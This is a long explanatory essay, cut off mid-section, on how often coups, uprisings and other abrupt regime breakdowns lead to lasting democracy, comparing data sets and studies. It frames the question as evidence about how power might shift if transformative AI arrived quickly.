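# How often abrupt power transitions produce lasting pluralism, and what this implies for transformative AI

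## What is being asked, and how is it measured?

An abrupt power transition is a change, within about two years, in who governs a country and under what rules. It can come through a coup, an uprising, a war, the collapse of a state or a negotiated exit, and it can lead to very different political systems. In Iran in 1979, mass protests drove out the Shah. Muslim clerics took power, arrested most of the old elite who had stayed in the country, and set up a new autocracy that still rules. In Portugal in April 1974, army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than four decades. Competitive elections followed within two years, and Portugal is still a democracy. But *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues), an annual survey from the University of Gothenburg, places it on a watchlist of countries close to a measurable decline.

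Tunisia became a democracy and then lost it. The dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in January 2011 after weeks of protests, and soldiers and civilians who had once supported him helped open up the system. The country adopted a new constitution in 2014. In July 2021 the elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament, sacked the government and began ruling by decree. Toda Peace Institute's *On the Erosion of Tunisia’s Once-Promising Democratisation Experiment* classes this as a self-coup, an unlawful extension of power by a leader who already holds office. The country has not recovered. Nord and colleagues count Israel as the only democracy in the Middle East and North Africa. In September 2026 Tunisia's highest court upheld prison sentences of up to 45 years in a case against opposition figures, lawyers and activists, according to ABC News' *Tunisia’s top court upholds opposition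 convictions in a state security case* (2026).

How often do abrupt transitions end in durable pluralism, as Portugal's did, and what sets those cases apart? Durable pluralism here means that several independent centres of power, and elections that the rulers can lose, are still in place ten years after the transition. Political scientists have studied this question for decades, but it also matters for transformative AI, which is AI able to do most economically and militarily important work, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. If such AI arrived quickly, it could shift power abruptly towards whoever controlled it, and past transitions are among the few sources of evidence on what might happen next. Sophia and Arslan, who reviewed the literature on democracy for the Safe AI Germany Incubator, expect that democratic backsliding might become more prominent in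 an age of advanced AI. They also suggest, as a very rough idea, that democracy spread when it did because complex states are hard to run with few people, and because mass armies consist of ordinary citizens, who are less inclined to back a ruler unconditionally. If that is right, AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove part of what has constrained autocrats.

### Leaders, regimes and spells

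*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who can constrain them. The article introduced a data set of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Its definition includes informal rules because many autocracies have a parliament and hold elections while the real decisions are made elsewhere. A change of leader may leave the rules in place, whereas a regime breakdown ends them, regardless of what follows. A spell of autocracy is an unbroken run of undemocratic years, so it can include several regimes in succession.

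Since 1925, Iran has had five leaders, two regimes and one spell. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy that year, and his son Mohammad Reza succeeded him in 1941. The 1979 revolution replaced the monarchy with a theocracy under a clerical Supreme Leader, Ruhollah Khomeini. Ali Khamenei took over in 1989. A US-Israeli strike killed him on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba became supreme leader a week later (Hafezi and McDowall 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*).

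It is fair to ask whether Iran got only a new leader in 2026. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions, with Mojtaba's own power unclear. In August, Mojtaba put a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards in charge of the country's top security council, and by December *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) described him as consolidating power. Guard leaders have belonged to the ruling elite since the revolution, so this still looks like a leader change inside a surviving regime. If the clergy lost their say altogether, a coder might well date a breakdown to 2026.

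What gets counted depends on these distinctions. Over the century, Iran adds four events to a list of leader changes, one to a list of regime breakdowns, and none to a list of spells that ended. The rate at which democracy follows the fall of a dictator therefore has a different denominator from the rate at which it follows the fall of a dictatorship. The differences are also large worldwide. Geddes and colleagues put the average time before a dictator's ouster at about seven years and the median life of an autocratic regime at 14, while the median spell, on one common measure, lasted 28.

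Mixing up the units has led good researchers to a wrong conclusion. *Democracy and Development*, by Adam Przeworski and his coauthors, used spells to test whether economic crises bring down dictatorships, and concluded that they do not. Geddes and colleagues point out that the analysis showed only that crises do not make democratisation more likely. A crisis could still replace one dictatorship with another, and spell data would not record the change.

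### Two ways of measuring democracy

Some scholars treat democracy as a condition that a country is either in or not in. Others treat it as a matter of degree.

Geddes and colleagues take the yes/no approach, using written rules. An autocracy begins when someone gains executive power by means other than a reasonably fair, competitive election in which at least a tenth of the population may vote. Indirect election by a mostly elected body does not start an autocracy, and neither does lawful succession to an elected leader. An autocracy also begins when an elected government changes the rules to limit competition in later elections, or when the military bars a popular party or dictates policy in important areas. It ends when an opponent of the incumbent wins a competitive election and takes office, when the government is removed by force and replaced by one with different rules, or when the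 ruling group itself changes the rules about who can lead or make policy. Years of foreign occupation, caretaker government during a transition to democracy, or no central government get separate labels, so that anarchy is not counted as autocracy.

The coders answer factual questions, such as how the regime fell and how many people died, and are not asked whether the press is free. The rules still involve some judgement. For example, a coup by officers of one ethnic group against a junta of another counts as a regime breakdown only in countries where ethnicity is central to political conflict. The data set stops in 2010, but its rules are easy to apply to later events. Under them, Saied's suspension of parliament would mark the start of a new autocracy.

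V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, is the leading example of the graded approach. Its electoral democracy index measures, from 0 to 1, how far a country meets political scientist Robert Dahl's conditions for "polyarchy": clean elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, of the media and of association. A graded index can show changes that a yes/no code cannot. For example, the United States fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025 but still counted as a democracy throughout.

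To count transitions, researchers have to draw a line somewhere on the scale, often at 0.4. With the line there, a country that moves from 0.39 to 0.41 counts as a new democracy though almost nothing in it has changed. *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes* (Lueders and Lust, 2017) describes a five-step version of the index that also has a cut point at 0.4, along with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators call the breakpoints between its regime categories arbitrary. Nord and colleagues partly account for this by marking countries close to the line as "grey zone" cases. Their best estimate is 87 democracies in the world at the end of 2025, within a range of 74 to 95.

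Iran in 1979 shows how much a transition's classification can depend on such choices. Polity, an older data set, scores countries from -10 to +10 on how they recruit their chief executive, what constrains that executive, and how open and competitive political participation is. One of its variables marks a change whenever the score moves by three points or more. Iran's score rose by several points when the monarchy fell, so this variable records the revolution as democratisation. Researchers who use the same scores but count only moves across the usual democracy threshold of 6 or 7 find no event in Iran. Under the rules of Geddes and colleagues, the revolution is a regime breakdown followed by a new autocracy, which is also how most people would describe it.

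This is an extreme case of a common problem. Lueders and Lust compared 13 data sets and found that they mostly match on which countries are democratic in a given year, with an average correlation of about 0.85, but match much less on when a country became democratic. At least one data set recorded a transition from autocracy to democracy in 457 country-years, but all the available data sets recorded one in only 14 of those. The number of such transitions since the Second World War ranges from 83 to 113 across data sets, partly because they cover different years. When Lueders and Lust reran the analyses in nine published articles with other measures of regime change, the findings often did not hold.

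Data sets agree somewhat more often on abrupt transitions, because coders tend to date transitions by conspicuous events. Among transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2010, the average share of data sets recording the same event was 35% in election years and 18% in other years. For breakdowns of democracy, it was 50% in years with a successful coup and 18% in years without one. Even 50% is poor agreement, so a finding about transitions that appears with only one measure deserves little weight.

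### Pluralism without democracy

A country can divide power among several groups and still exclude most people from it. In 1688 leading English politicians invited William of Orange to invade, and the Bill of Rights that followed strengthened Parliament against the Crown, provided for free parliamentary elections, and forbade a standing army without Parliament's consent. After that, no one could rule England alone, but only a small minority of adults could vote. According to Sophia and Arslan, reforms had extended the vote to 60% of working-class men by 1884. Women gained it on equal terms only in 1928. England after 1688 would fit the category that Geddes and colleagues call oligarchy, which covers regimes that choose leaders in competitive elections while most of the population has no vote. They count oligarchy as a kind of autocracy and give South Africa before 1994 as their example.

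States can keep one another's power in check without being pluralist themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other for four decades, but Soviet citizens could not vote out their rulers until the last few years of that period. Similarly, several governments might each control powerful AI and hold one another in check while tolerating no rivals at home. That would matter a great deal for war and peace, but it would not be pluralism in the sense used here.

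The large data sets record democracy, so democracy has to serve as the main proxy for pluralism. A count of democracies understates pluralism because it leaves out oligarchies with real internal checks. Such regimes were rare after 1946, so the error is small in modern data, but it would be serious for conclusions drawn from early modern Europe. An electoral index can also overstate pluralism by staying fairly high while independent centres of power weaken. V-Dem's separate liberal democracy index adds courts, legislatures and the rule of law to the electoral components. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on that index in 2025, a much steeper drop than on the electoral one.

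### Base rates and reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases of the same kind, and a base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. In an invented example, 50 autocracies fall abruptly, 20 of them become democracies, and 15 of those are still democracies ten years later. The base rate for democracy is 20 in 50, or 40%. The base rate for durable democracy is 15 in 50, or 30%, which is the 40% that democratised multiplied by the 75% of new democracies that lasted.

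Suppose that 25 of the 50 regimes were overthrown by force, and that only three of these were followed by a lasting democracy. A forecaster looking at a new violent overthrow could put the chance of lasting democracy at 30%, using the whole set, or 12%, using only the violent cases. The violent cases resemble the new one more closely, but the 12% estimate rests on three successes, so reclassifying a single disputed case would change it by four percentage points.

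Tunisia is such a case. Ben Ali fled in January 2011 and Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, so Tunisian democracy passes a ten-year test by six months if counted from Ben Ali's flight, but fails it if counted from the first free election, in October 2011. It fails a twenty-year test either way. If Tunisia were the doubtful case among those 25, counting it as a success would raise the rate from 12% to 16%.

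Choosing the reference class is harder than calculating the rate. When the Arab uprisings began, the political scientist Lucan Way proposed the collapse of communism in 1989–91 as a guide to how they would turn out. Geddes and colleagues thought those transitions were too few and too unusual. They preferred to start from nearly all transitions since the Second World War, then adjust for the type of regime and how it fell. The choice is harder still for transformative AI because no past transition involved it. Any reference class has to rest on a partial similarity, such as a small group seizing the state or one country suddenly outmatching its rivals.

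## How often does the fall of an autocracy lead to democracy?

Between 1946 and 2010, the fall of an autocracy led to democracy less than half the time. It more often led to another autocracy, according to the data set from Geddes and colleagues, which covers independent countries with more than a million people.

Democracy is less likely to follow the fall of a ruler than the fall of a regime. About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and fewer than half of those led to democracy. Democracy therefore followed less than a quarter of leadership changes.

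The starting estimate of the chance that democracy follows depends on how much an observer already knows. It is below a quarter when a dictator has just died or fled and nobody can tell whether the ruling group will hold together. It rises towards a half once the group has clearly lost control. Both figures count all new democracies, including some that soon collapsed.

### How autocracies ended

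At the end of 2010, 57 of the 280 regimes in the data set were still in power, according to *all_gwf_periods*, a documentation page for the same data, which leaves 223 breakdowns. (The original article puts the number still in power at 54.) Some breakdowns led to neither democracy nor a new autocracy, because warlords or foreign troops took over or the state ceased to exist.

Military coups ended 77 of the regimes, more than any other cause. Popular uprisings ended 38, and insurgents or other fighters in a civil war ended 17. In 28 cases the incumbent lost an election, and in 31 an opponent won a competitive election in which no incumbent ran. In the other 32, a foreign power invaded, insiders or a newly chosen autocrat changed the rules, or the state disappeared or lost control of most of its territory. More than half of the breakdowns, 125, caused no deaths, while 28 caused more than 1,000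 each.

Geddes and colleagues divided the breakdowns into coerced ones (coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions) and uncoerced ones (elections and rule changes made by insiders). Democracy followed fewer than one in five of the coerced breakdowns but nearly three quarters of the uncoerced ones.

Breakdowns without deaths also led to democracy more often than violent ones, though by a smaller margin. This comparison excludes the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, where foreign occupation ended the regime. Some coerced breakdowns were bloodless, since officers can sometimes seize a capital without firing a shot. Coups, uprisings and insurgencies account for 132 of the 223 breakdowns, so at most 91 were uncoerced. Since 125 breakdowns involved no deaths, at least 34 of those were coerced.

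The gap between coerced and uncoerced exits is very large, but part of it comes from the coding rules. An election counts as the end of an autocracy only once an opponent has won and taken office, and by then the country already meets most of the criteria for a democracy. If the opposition loses the vote, or wins it and the army refuses to hand over power, the data record no breakdown. The three-quarters rate therefore largely describes elections that the opposition has already won, so it isn't a good estimate of the chance of democracy when a dictator announces an election.

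### Which autocracies became democracies

Military regimes were the only type that gave way to democracy more often than to another autocracy. The label covers only regimes in which other officers can constrain the leader. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but he shut most of the military out of decisions, so Geddes and colleagues class his rule as personalist. Military regimes also broke down more often than any other type, at a rate of about 13% a year, compared with about 2% for monarchies.

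Personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments, were the least likely of the three main types to be followed by democracy. Dominant-party regimes ranked second, but over the whole period they too were followed by a new autocracy more often than by democracy.

Autocratic monarchy ended in eight countries, too few to give a meaningful rate. Democracy replaced it in only one, Nepal, where the king accepted constitutional limits in 1991. A later king took back unconstitutional power, and the country democratised again in 2006. Elsewhere, the overthrow of a monarch opened the way for Khomeini in Iran, Gaddafi in Libya, a line of military-backed rulers in Egypt, and a series of coup leaders and eventually Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Long civil wars followed in Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

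After the Cold War, the fall of an autocracy led to democracy more often. Between 1990 and 2010, a period that began with the collapse of communism in Europe, democracy followed about two-thirds of dominant-party breakdowns and about half of personalist ones. Military regimes were still the most likely to give way to democracy, and personalist regimes the least likely.

Geddes and colleagues' figures are raw proportions, with no controls for other differences between the cases. Features of a society, or of the old regime, may explain both how the regime fell and what came after it. Geddes and colleagues warn against treating the figures as advice, for instance by concluding that an opposition could almost quadruple its chances of democracy by avoiding force.

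Coercion ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60% of the dominant-party ones, but fewer than half of the military ones. A low rate of democracy after coups and uprisings might therefore reflect the kind of regime that ends this way. Personalist regimes might also lead to democracy less often because they usually end by force. Their leaders often resist negotiation because they have good reason to fear prison or death after losing power. Geddes and colleagues offer two other possible explanations: the conditions that let one person take over a state may also be bad for democracy, or one-person rule may itself destroy the organisations that a democracy needs. These proportions are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

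A forced transition can still end in democracy. About two thirds of the transitions from personalist rule to democracy were forced, so waiting for a peaceful exit would have ruled out most of them.

### Other counts, and the years since 2010

Hadenius and Teorell (2006), in *Authoritarian Regimes*, found a lower rate of transition to democracy for the years 1972 to 2003. Of the 344 periods of authoritarian rule that ended in a change of regime, 79 (23%) ended in democracy and the rest in another form of authoritarian rule. The lower rate is surprising at first sight, because these years include many of the best-known transitions to democracy and so should show a higher rate than data going back to 1946.

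The explanation lies mostly in what counts as a change. Hadenius and Teorell sort autocracies into types by how rulers keep power, such as inheritance, military force or elections with one party or several, and they record a change whenever a country moves from one type to another. They list Portugal as a one-party state until 1973, a military regime in 1974, a limited multiparty regime (one that allows some opposition candidates but falls short of democracy) in 1975, and a democracy from 1976. Most people would call this one successful transition, but Hadenius and Teorell count three regime changes, two of them from one type of autocracy to another.

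Mexico shows the same thing happening more slowly. Hadenius and Teorell record one change in 1988, when the ruling party's share of seats fell below two thirds, and another in 1999, when the country's scores crossed their threshold for democracy, although the same party held the presidency throughout. Geddes and colleagues code a single Mexican regime from 1915 to 2000, which ended when the opposition won.

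The treatment of new states also affects the count a little. Hadenius and Teorell treat the successors of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia as new countries with no previous regime. Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia enter the data as democracies in 1991, so they are not among the 79 transitions to democracy. Turkmenistan enters as a one-party state, so it is not counted as a transition to another autocracy either.

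The 77% and the figure from Geddes and colleagues measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. The Geddes data fit abrupt transitions better, because Geddes and colleagues do not count a shift like Mexico's in 1988 as a breakdown. The finer steps are still useful for seeing where new democracies came from. About 45 of the 79 shifts to democracy started from a limited multiparty regime in which no party held two thirds of the seats. Some of these countries had been democracies before. When Hadenius and Teorell left out cases such as Brazil and Honduras, which had hovered around the threshold for democracy, the number fell to about 27, but this was still by far the most common route. Many of the countries that became democracies therefore already had opposition parties in parliament.

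Neither headline figure covers the years since 2010. According to *Regime Failure*, an entry in the University of Gothenburg's QoG data catalogue, the version of the Geddes series that the catalogue's staff downloaded in November 2025 was last updated in June 2014.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) introduced data on more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, extending the coverage of the Geddes data in both directions. Coups and changes steered by the incumbents were the most common ways for these regimes to end. The newer series also counts smaller changes as breakdowns. For the years both cover, it has 925 regimes, against 280 autocracies and 207 democratic episodes in the Geddes data. Iran has four breakdowns since 1925 instead of one: the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941, the coup of 1953, the flight of the Shah in January 1979,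 and the end that April of the confused interlude that followed. Counting such interludes as regimes would tend to lower the share of breakdowns that lead to democracy, much as it does for Portugal in the Hadenius and Teorell data.

The Arab uprisings offer a small test of the post-1990 rates on cases outside the data. Going by regime type alone, Geddes and colleagues put the chance of democracy at 67% for Tunisia and Egypt and 50% for Libya and Yemen. Those rates imply that two or three of the four would democratise, but Geddes and colleagues expected worse because all four transitions were coerced and those in Egypt, Libya and Yemen were very violent. Only Tunisia became a democracy for more than a year or so, and none of the four is one today. Four cases are too few to overturn a rate, especially when the uprisings influenced one another. Still, the result is closer to the rate for coerced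 breakdowns, which predicts fewer than one success in four.

### Why so many democracies have violence behind them

Many new democracies had a coup or civil war in their recent past, even though coerced breakdowns rarely led to democracy. In *Shock to the System*, Miller (2021) examined 139 transitions to democracy since 1800 and found that more than nine in ten happened in one of two ways. Some followed a violent shock, which could be a coup, a civil war, an assassination, defeat in a foreign war, or the withdrawal of an autocratic power that had dominated the country. In others, an established ruling party allowed democratic elections and later won power in them.

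In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Michael Miller on the Unexpected Paths to Democratization* (2021), Miller estimated that about 100 of the 139 transitions followed a shock and 37 took the ruling-party route. Ten cases fall in both groups, so the two routes together account for about 127 transitions, or 91%. In *Michael K. Miller's "Shock to the System"* (2021), a short introduction to the book, he says nearly three in four transitions followed a shock. Over the two decades before the book, however, the two routes were about equally common.

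The people behind these shocks were seldom trying to create a democracy. In Miller's account, most were elites fighting one another for power, and democracy came a couple of years later, when the winners felt insecure and faced pressure to open up the system. Civil wars led to democracy mostly when they ended in stalemate.

Violent shocks precede most democratisations, yet forced breakdowns seldom lead to democracy. The proportions differ largely because Miller starts with democratisations and checks whether a shock came before, while Geddes and colleagues start with breakdowns and check what came next.

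Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 1,000 five-year stretches of autocratic rule include a violent shock, and that democracy follows in 15% of the stretches with a shock and 5% of the rest. Then 75 of the 100 democratisations would follow a shock. But 425 of the 500 stretches with a shock, or 85%, would not lead to democracy.

The gap of 10 percentage points in this example is realistic. Miller told Democracy Paradox that a shock raises the chance of democratisation by 3 or 4 points in the following year and by perhaps 10 to 15 points over five years. Most shocks lead to a new autocrat or a period of chaos.

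This does not fully reconcile the two findings, because the Geddes data also imply a share of democratisations that followed coercion. Coups, uprisings and insurgencies account for about 60% of the breakdowns. If one in five coerced breakdowns and three in four uncoerced ones led to democracy, every 100 breakdowns would produce 12 democracies by coercion and 30 without it, so about 70% of democratisations would have come through an uncoerced exit. (If all 32 of the breakdowns with other causes were also coerced, the share would be lower but still above half.) Yet Miller finds a violent shock behind about 70% of democratisations.

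The remaining difference is timing. Geddes and colleagues code the event that finally removed the old regime, whereas Miller also counts earlier shocks. Argentina's military rulers lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982 and gave way to an elected civilian government the next year. Miller's list of shocks includes defeat in war, but under Geddes and colleagues' rules, an election ended the regime.

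The invented example can include this too. Suppose the 100 democratisations break down as follows.

| Path to democracy | Number | Recent violent shock? | How the last autocrats left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coup or rebellion drives out the autocrats, and democracy follows directly | 25 | Yes | Coerced |
| A shock weakens the regime, and the rulers later leave through an election or a negotiated change of rules | 50 | Yes | Uncoerced |
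| The rulers leave through an election or a negotiated change of rules, with no recent shock | 25 | No | Uncoerced |

Of these 100 democratisations, 75 follow a violent shock and 75 end in an uncoerced exit, with the 50 in the middle row counted in both totals. Another 150 breakdowns lead to a new autocracy, 125 of them coerced and 25 uncoerced. Democracy therefore follows 25 of the 150 coerced breakdowns (one in six), 75 of the 100 uncoerced ones, and 100 of all 250 (40%). All these proportions are close to those in the real data.

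The two studies also treat ruling parties differently. Miller cites Taiwan as a case where the ruling party democratised and kept winning. Hadenius and Teorell class it as a democracy from 1993, but Geddes and colleagues date the end of its autocracy to 2000, when the ruling party lost the presidency. Under their rules, a party that stays in power by winning fair elections can delay the recorded end of the autocracy until it loses.

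A forecast for the five years after a seizure of power should also be somewhat more hopeful than the low rate for coerced breakdowns suggests, because that rate counts only the regime that comes next. Suppose officers overthrow a dictator, govern as a junta for three years, and then hand power to an elected government. The Geddes data would record a coerced breakdown that led to autocracy, then an uncoerced breakdown that led to democracy. The coup would not count as leading to democracy, even though it may have destabilised the old order. Still, the forecast should not be much more hopeful, because a shock adds only 10 to 15 points. Miller thinks foreign governments should not sponsor coups, since most would fail to bring democracy and people would die, but should press the new rulers for elections once a coup has happened.

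## What follows a coup?

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. A successful coup against a dictator can have three outcomes. Sometimes only the leader changes, as in Nigeria in 1975, when Brigadier Murtala Muhammad ousted General Yakubu Gowon. Sometimes a new autocracy begins, as in Uganda in 1971 under Idi Amin. Sometimes the officers hand power to an elected government, as in Niger after the coups of 1999 and 2010.

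In 2016 the team behind the Geddes data and a fourth researcher counted how often successful coups against dictatorships led to democracy, a new autocracy or only a change of leader. Democracy followed within two years after 14% of the coups between 1950 and 1989, and after 40% of those between 1990 and 2015. A new autocracy was the most common result in both periods, at 56% and then 50%. Coups that changed only the leader fell from about 30% of the total to 10%, which accounts for most of the increase in democracy. The new dictatorships tended to be more repressive than the ones they replaced.

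About half of all coup attempts fail, and failed attempts rarely change the regime. Democracy followed 6% of failed coups, and a new autocracy followed 3%.

The 40% rests on very few cases. To study killings of civilians, the same researchers listed 49 coup attempts in dictatorships between 1990 and 2014, of which 30 failed. Of the 19 that succeeded, seven (37%) brought democracy, seven brought a new autocracy and five brought only a new leader. If these 19 coups were independent and each had the same chance of bringing democracy, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 59%. The true rate could therefore be not much higher than during the Cold War, or more than half. This range is probably too narrow, because the coups were not independent, with several in Niger alone.

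New autocracies also make up 37% of this list, compared with 50% of the main count, although the two cover almost the same period. Moving only two or three coups from one category to another would produce a gap that size.

### Would democracy have come anyway?

A dictatorship that has just had a coup may already have been close to collapse, or it may be of a kind that often becomes democratic. Thyne and Powell, in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, studied authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008 and concluded that coups do open a path to democracy. They thought even a failed coup might help, by showing a dictator that the army's support was slipping and that negotiating an exit would be safer than waiting for the next attempt.

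The Geddes team objected that Thyne and Powell's analysis left out military rule. Juntas often use coups to change leaders, and they are also the autocracies most likely to give way to democracy, so coups and democratisation will tend to occur together even if neither causes the other. In a hypothetical sample with 1,000 years of military rule and 1,000 of civilian autocracy, military regimes might have a 10% chance of becoming democratic in any year and civilian ones a 2% chance, whether or not there has been a recent coup. If there was a recent coup in 400 of the military years and 100 of the civilian ones, democracy would follow 42 of the 500 years with a recent coup (8.4%) and 78 of the other 1,500 (5.2%). Coups look helpful in this example only because most of them happen in military regimes. When the Geddes team added a control for military rule to Thyne and Powell's analysis, the link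 between coups and democratisation was no longer robust.

In their own analysis, they compared each regime only with itself. For each of 285 dictatorships, they asked whether the regime was more likely to end in the year of a coup and the two years after it than at other times. This comparison, called a fixed-effects model, is unaffected by anything that stays the same throughout a regime's life, such as its colonial history, the way it seized power or whether officers run it.

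During the Cold War, a successful coup had no association with democratisation in this model. Afterwards, the association was positive but not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a useful one. The association with a new autocracy was much clearer. A recent coup raised its probability by 19 percentage points during the Cold War and 27 points afterwards.

Michael Miller then pointed out that the method discards many of the most relevant cases. If a coup creates a junta that lasts only a year or two, all its years fall within the period after a coup. There are no ordinary years to compare them with, so the junta contributes nothing to the estimate. This was true of 16 regimes after 1990, eight of which gave way to democracy. When Miller compared years within the same country rather than the same regime, he did find that coups after the Cold War were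 associated with democratisation.

The Geddes team replied that they had reported the same result in their appendix, and noted that many of these short-lived juntas had come to power by overthrowing a democracy. Thailand's junta of 2006–07 is one example, and it would be odd to credit a coup with restoring the democracy it had destroyed. Without such cases, the disagreement concerns only four transitions, in Haiti after 1988, Guinea-Bissau after 2003, Niger after 2010 and Egypt after 2011.

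None of these four countries is a strong example of durable pluralism. Soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, Guinea-Bissau's government in 2012 and Egypt's president in 2013. Niger's democracy lasted a little over ten years, until the coup of 2023. Miller may have the better statistical argument, since excluding half of the relevant successes seems a large sacrifice for a clean comparison. Even so, the disputed cases are mainly evidence about short-lived democracy.

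Other evidence suggests that democracy after a coup is fragile. In *Debunking the Myth of the “Good” Coup d’État in Africa*, Andrew C. Miller looked at earlier African coups that had led to brief democratic transitions, and thought they were unlikely to produce durable democracy. Mali is an exception, since the democracy that followed its 1991 coup survived until 2012. Michael Miller found that half of all democratic transitions after coups worldwide failed within ten years. If the same rate applied to the recent coups, the 40% chance of democracy would imply about a 20% chance of democracy that lasts more than ten years.

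### Aid and elections

Coups started to produce more elections around 1990, and Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, gave most of the credit to Western donors. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies sometimes helped coup plotters and sometimes opposed them, depending on which side the plotters were on. After the Soviet Union collapsed, donors had less reason to tolerate a friendly junta. The European Union committed in 1991 to defending elected governments, and since 1997 US law has required the president to suspend aid to a country after a coup.

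Their theory treats a coup as two decisions: whether to seize power, and whether to keep it or call an election. Suppose full control is worth 1 to a plotter, the policies voters would choose are worth 0.5, and losing power is worth nothing. A junta with a 70% chance of surviving without an election expects 0.7 from staying in power, so it stays. If the loss of aid cuts that chance to 40%, calling an election is better. This also makes the coup less attractive. With an even chance of success, its value falls from 0.35 to 0.25, so an officer who values the status quo at 0.3 no longer attempts it. The theory therefore predicts that coups will become rarer and will more often lead to elections, and both happened.

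Competitive elections followed within five years of 25% of the coups between 1960 and 1990 and 74% of those between 1991 and 2004. In the later period, countries that depended heavily on Western aid moved to elections faster. Goemans and Marinov estimated the yearly probability of an election at 12% with low dependence on aid and 30% with high dependence. Before 1991, aid made no detectable difference. After the 1999 coup in Niger, where aid paid for some 80% of the government's operating budget, the new leader promptly assured the European Union that elections would come soon. *Coups and Democracy* (2013), the published version of their study, makes the same argument.

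The change in the role of aid after 1991 is good but not conclusive evidence for the theory, because much else changed at the same time and the statistical result for the later period comes from only 46 countries.

The 74% is also much higher than the Geddes team's 40%. The longer window explains some of the difference. Goemans and Marinov also included coups against democracies, after which elections tend to return quickly. And they counted any election in which an opposition could compete for the leader's office, whether or not it was fair.

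Oxford University Press's *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy* argues that this last choice makes coups look better than they are, because rulers can hold elections for show and make sure they win. After coups since 1991, countries' scores on the 21-point Polity scale rose by less than one point on average over five years. Outside pressure is uneven. When Egypt's army removed the elected president Mohamed Morsi in 2013, the United States avoided the word "coup", which would have triggered automatic sanctions, and Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered Egypt $12 billion.

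Some of the elections were real contests, however. In about three quarters of the post-Cold War cases that Goemans and Marinov could check, the coup leader was out of power after the vote, and international observers judged 82% of the contests they monitored to be free of fraud. An average change can also be small because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) compared Polity scores before each coup with those two years later, and found that more than a third of coups in sub-Saharan Africa since 1990 were followed by some liberalisation. Over the whole period since the Second World War, coups had more often reinforced autocracy.

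### Coups with crowds behind them

Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, tried to explain why coups make some countries more democratic and others less. In their data from 1950 to 2019, a country's Polity score changed in 25% of the years during or shortly after a coup attempt and in 6% of other years. Rises and falls were about equally likely after coups. They argued that the direction depends on mass mobilisation, which they measured by nonviolent campaigns for regime change with more than 1,000 participants.

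Fewer than half of coup leaders last two years in office. More than a third of leaders who lose power by irregular means are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2% of those who leave by regular means. If crowds are protesting, shooting at them might split the army, while promising elections could win the new ruler some allies. If there are no protests, the main danger comes from other officers, whom new rulers usually purge or buy off.

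Portugal shows how this can work. The officers who overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974 wanted to end the country's colonial wars and reform relations between the army and the government, and did not at first aim for democracy. Some of them were close to the Communist Party, and many people feared that they would set up a Marxist dictatorship. But huge crowds celebrated the fall of the old regime, and in 1975 anti-communist rallies strengthened the moderate officers against the radicals. In most cases where mass protest and a coup coincide, the protest comes first, but in Portugal the crowds came out after the coup.

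The statistical model halves an event's weight every two years, so a protest movement can still count after it has ended. Among countries that were not already democracies, the immediate effects on the Polity score were roughly as follows.

| Event | Estimated change in Polity score |
|---|---|
| Successful coup, no mobilisation | −1.0 |
| Mobilisation, no coup | +1.1 |
| Successful coup with mobilisation | +1.7 |
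| Failed coup with mobilisation | +2.3 |

These figures are sums of the coefficients that Dahl and Gleditsch report, and each has a wide margin of error. Most of the benefit seems to come from mobilisation, with a successful coup adding about 0.6 points. The estimates are too imprecise to show that failed coups do better than successful ones. A country can also gain on the Polity scale without becoming a democracy, as Iran did in 1979.

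In *Revolutions and the Military*, Koehler and Albrecht (2019) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined 77 mass uprisings against nondemocratic governments since 1945 and found that the army staged a coup in 22 of them, succeeding every time. Senior officers staged most of these coups, removing an unpopular leader to protect the rest of the system and their own place in it. Koehler and Albrecht call these "rollback coups" and expect less democracy from them than from coups outside mass uprisings.

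Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an uprising. Koehler and Albrecht required at least 50,000 protesters or 3% of the population, from more than one social group, in protests that usually lasted a week or more. Dahl and Gleditsch used a much looser definition, and their outcome measure includes partial liberalisation. Koehler and Albrecht's 22 coups include Morsi's removal in 2013, although the Geddes data treat Egypt as a democracy at the time. They also include Mali in 1991, where the army did hand over power. In a set this small, a few such cases matter a great deal. It seems safest to conclude that crowds improve the odds when they can go on threatening the new rulers, and that a coup launched to end the protests is a bad sign.

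### Insiders and outsiders

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) sorts 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by whether the officers who led them already belonged to the political elite. Insiders include defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a junta. Outsiders are mostly of junior or middle rank, but the distinction is based on political power. Colonel Nasser counts as an outsider in 1952, when he helped overthrow Egypt's king, and as an insider in 1954, when he pushed General Naguib aside, because by then he sat on the junta.

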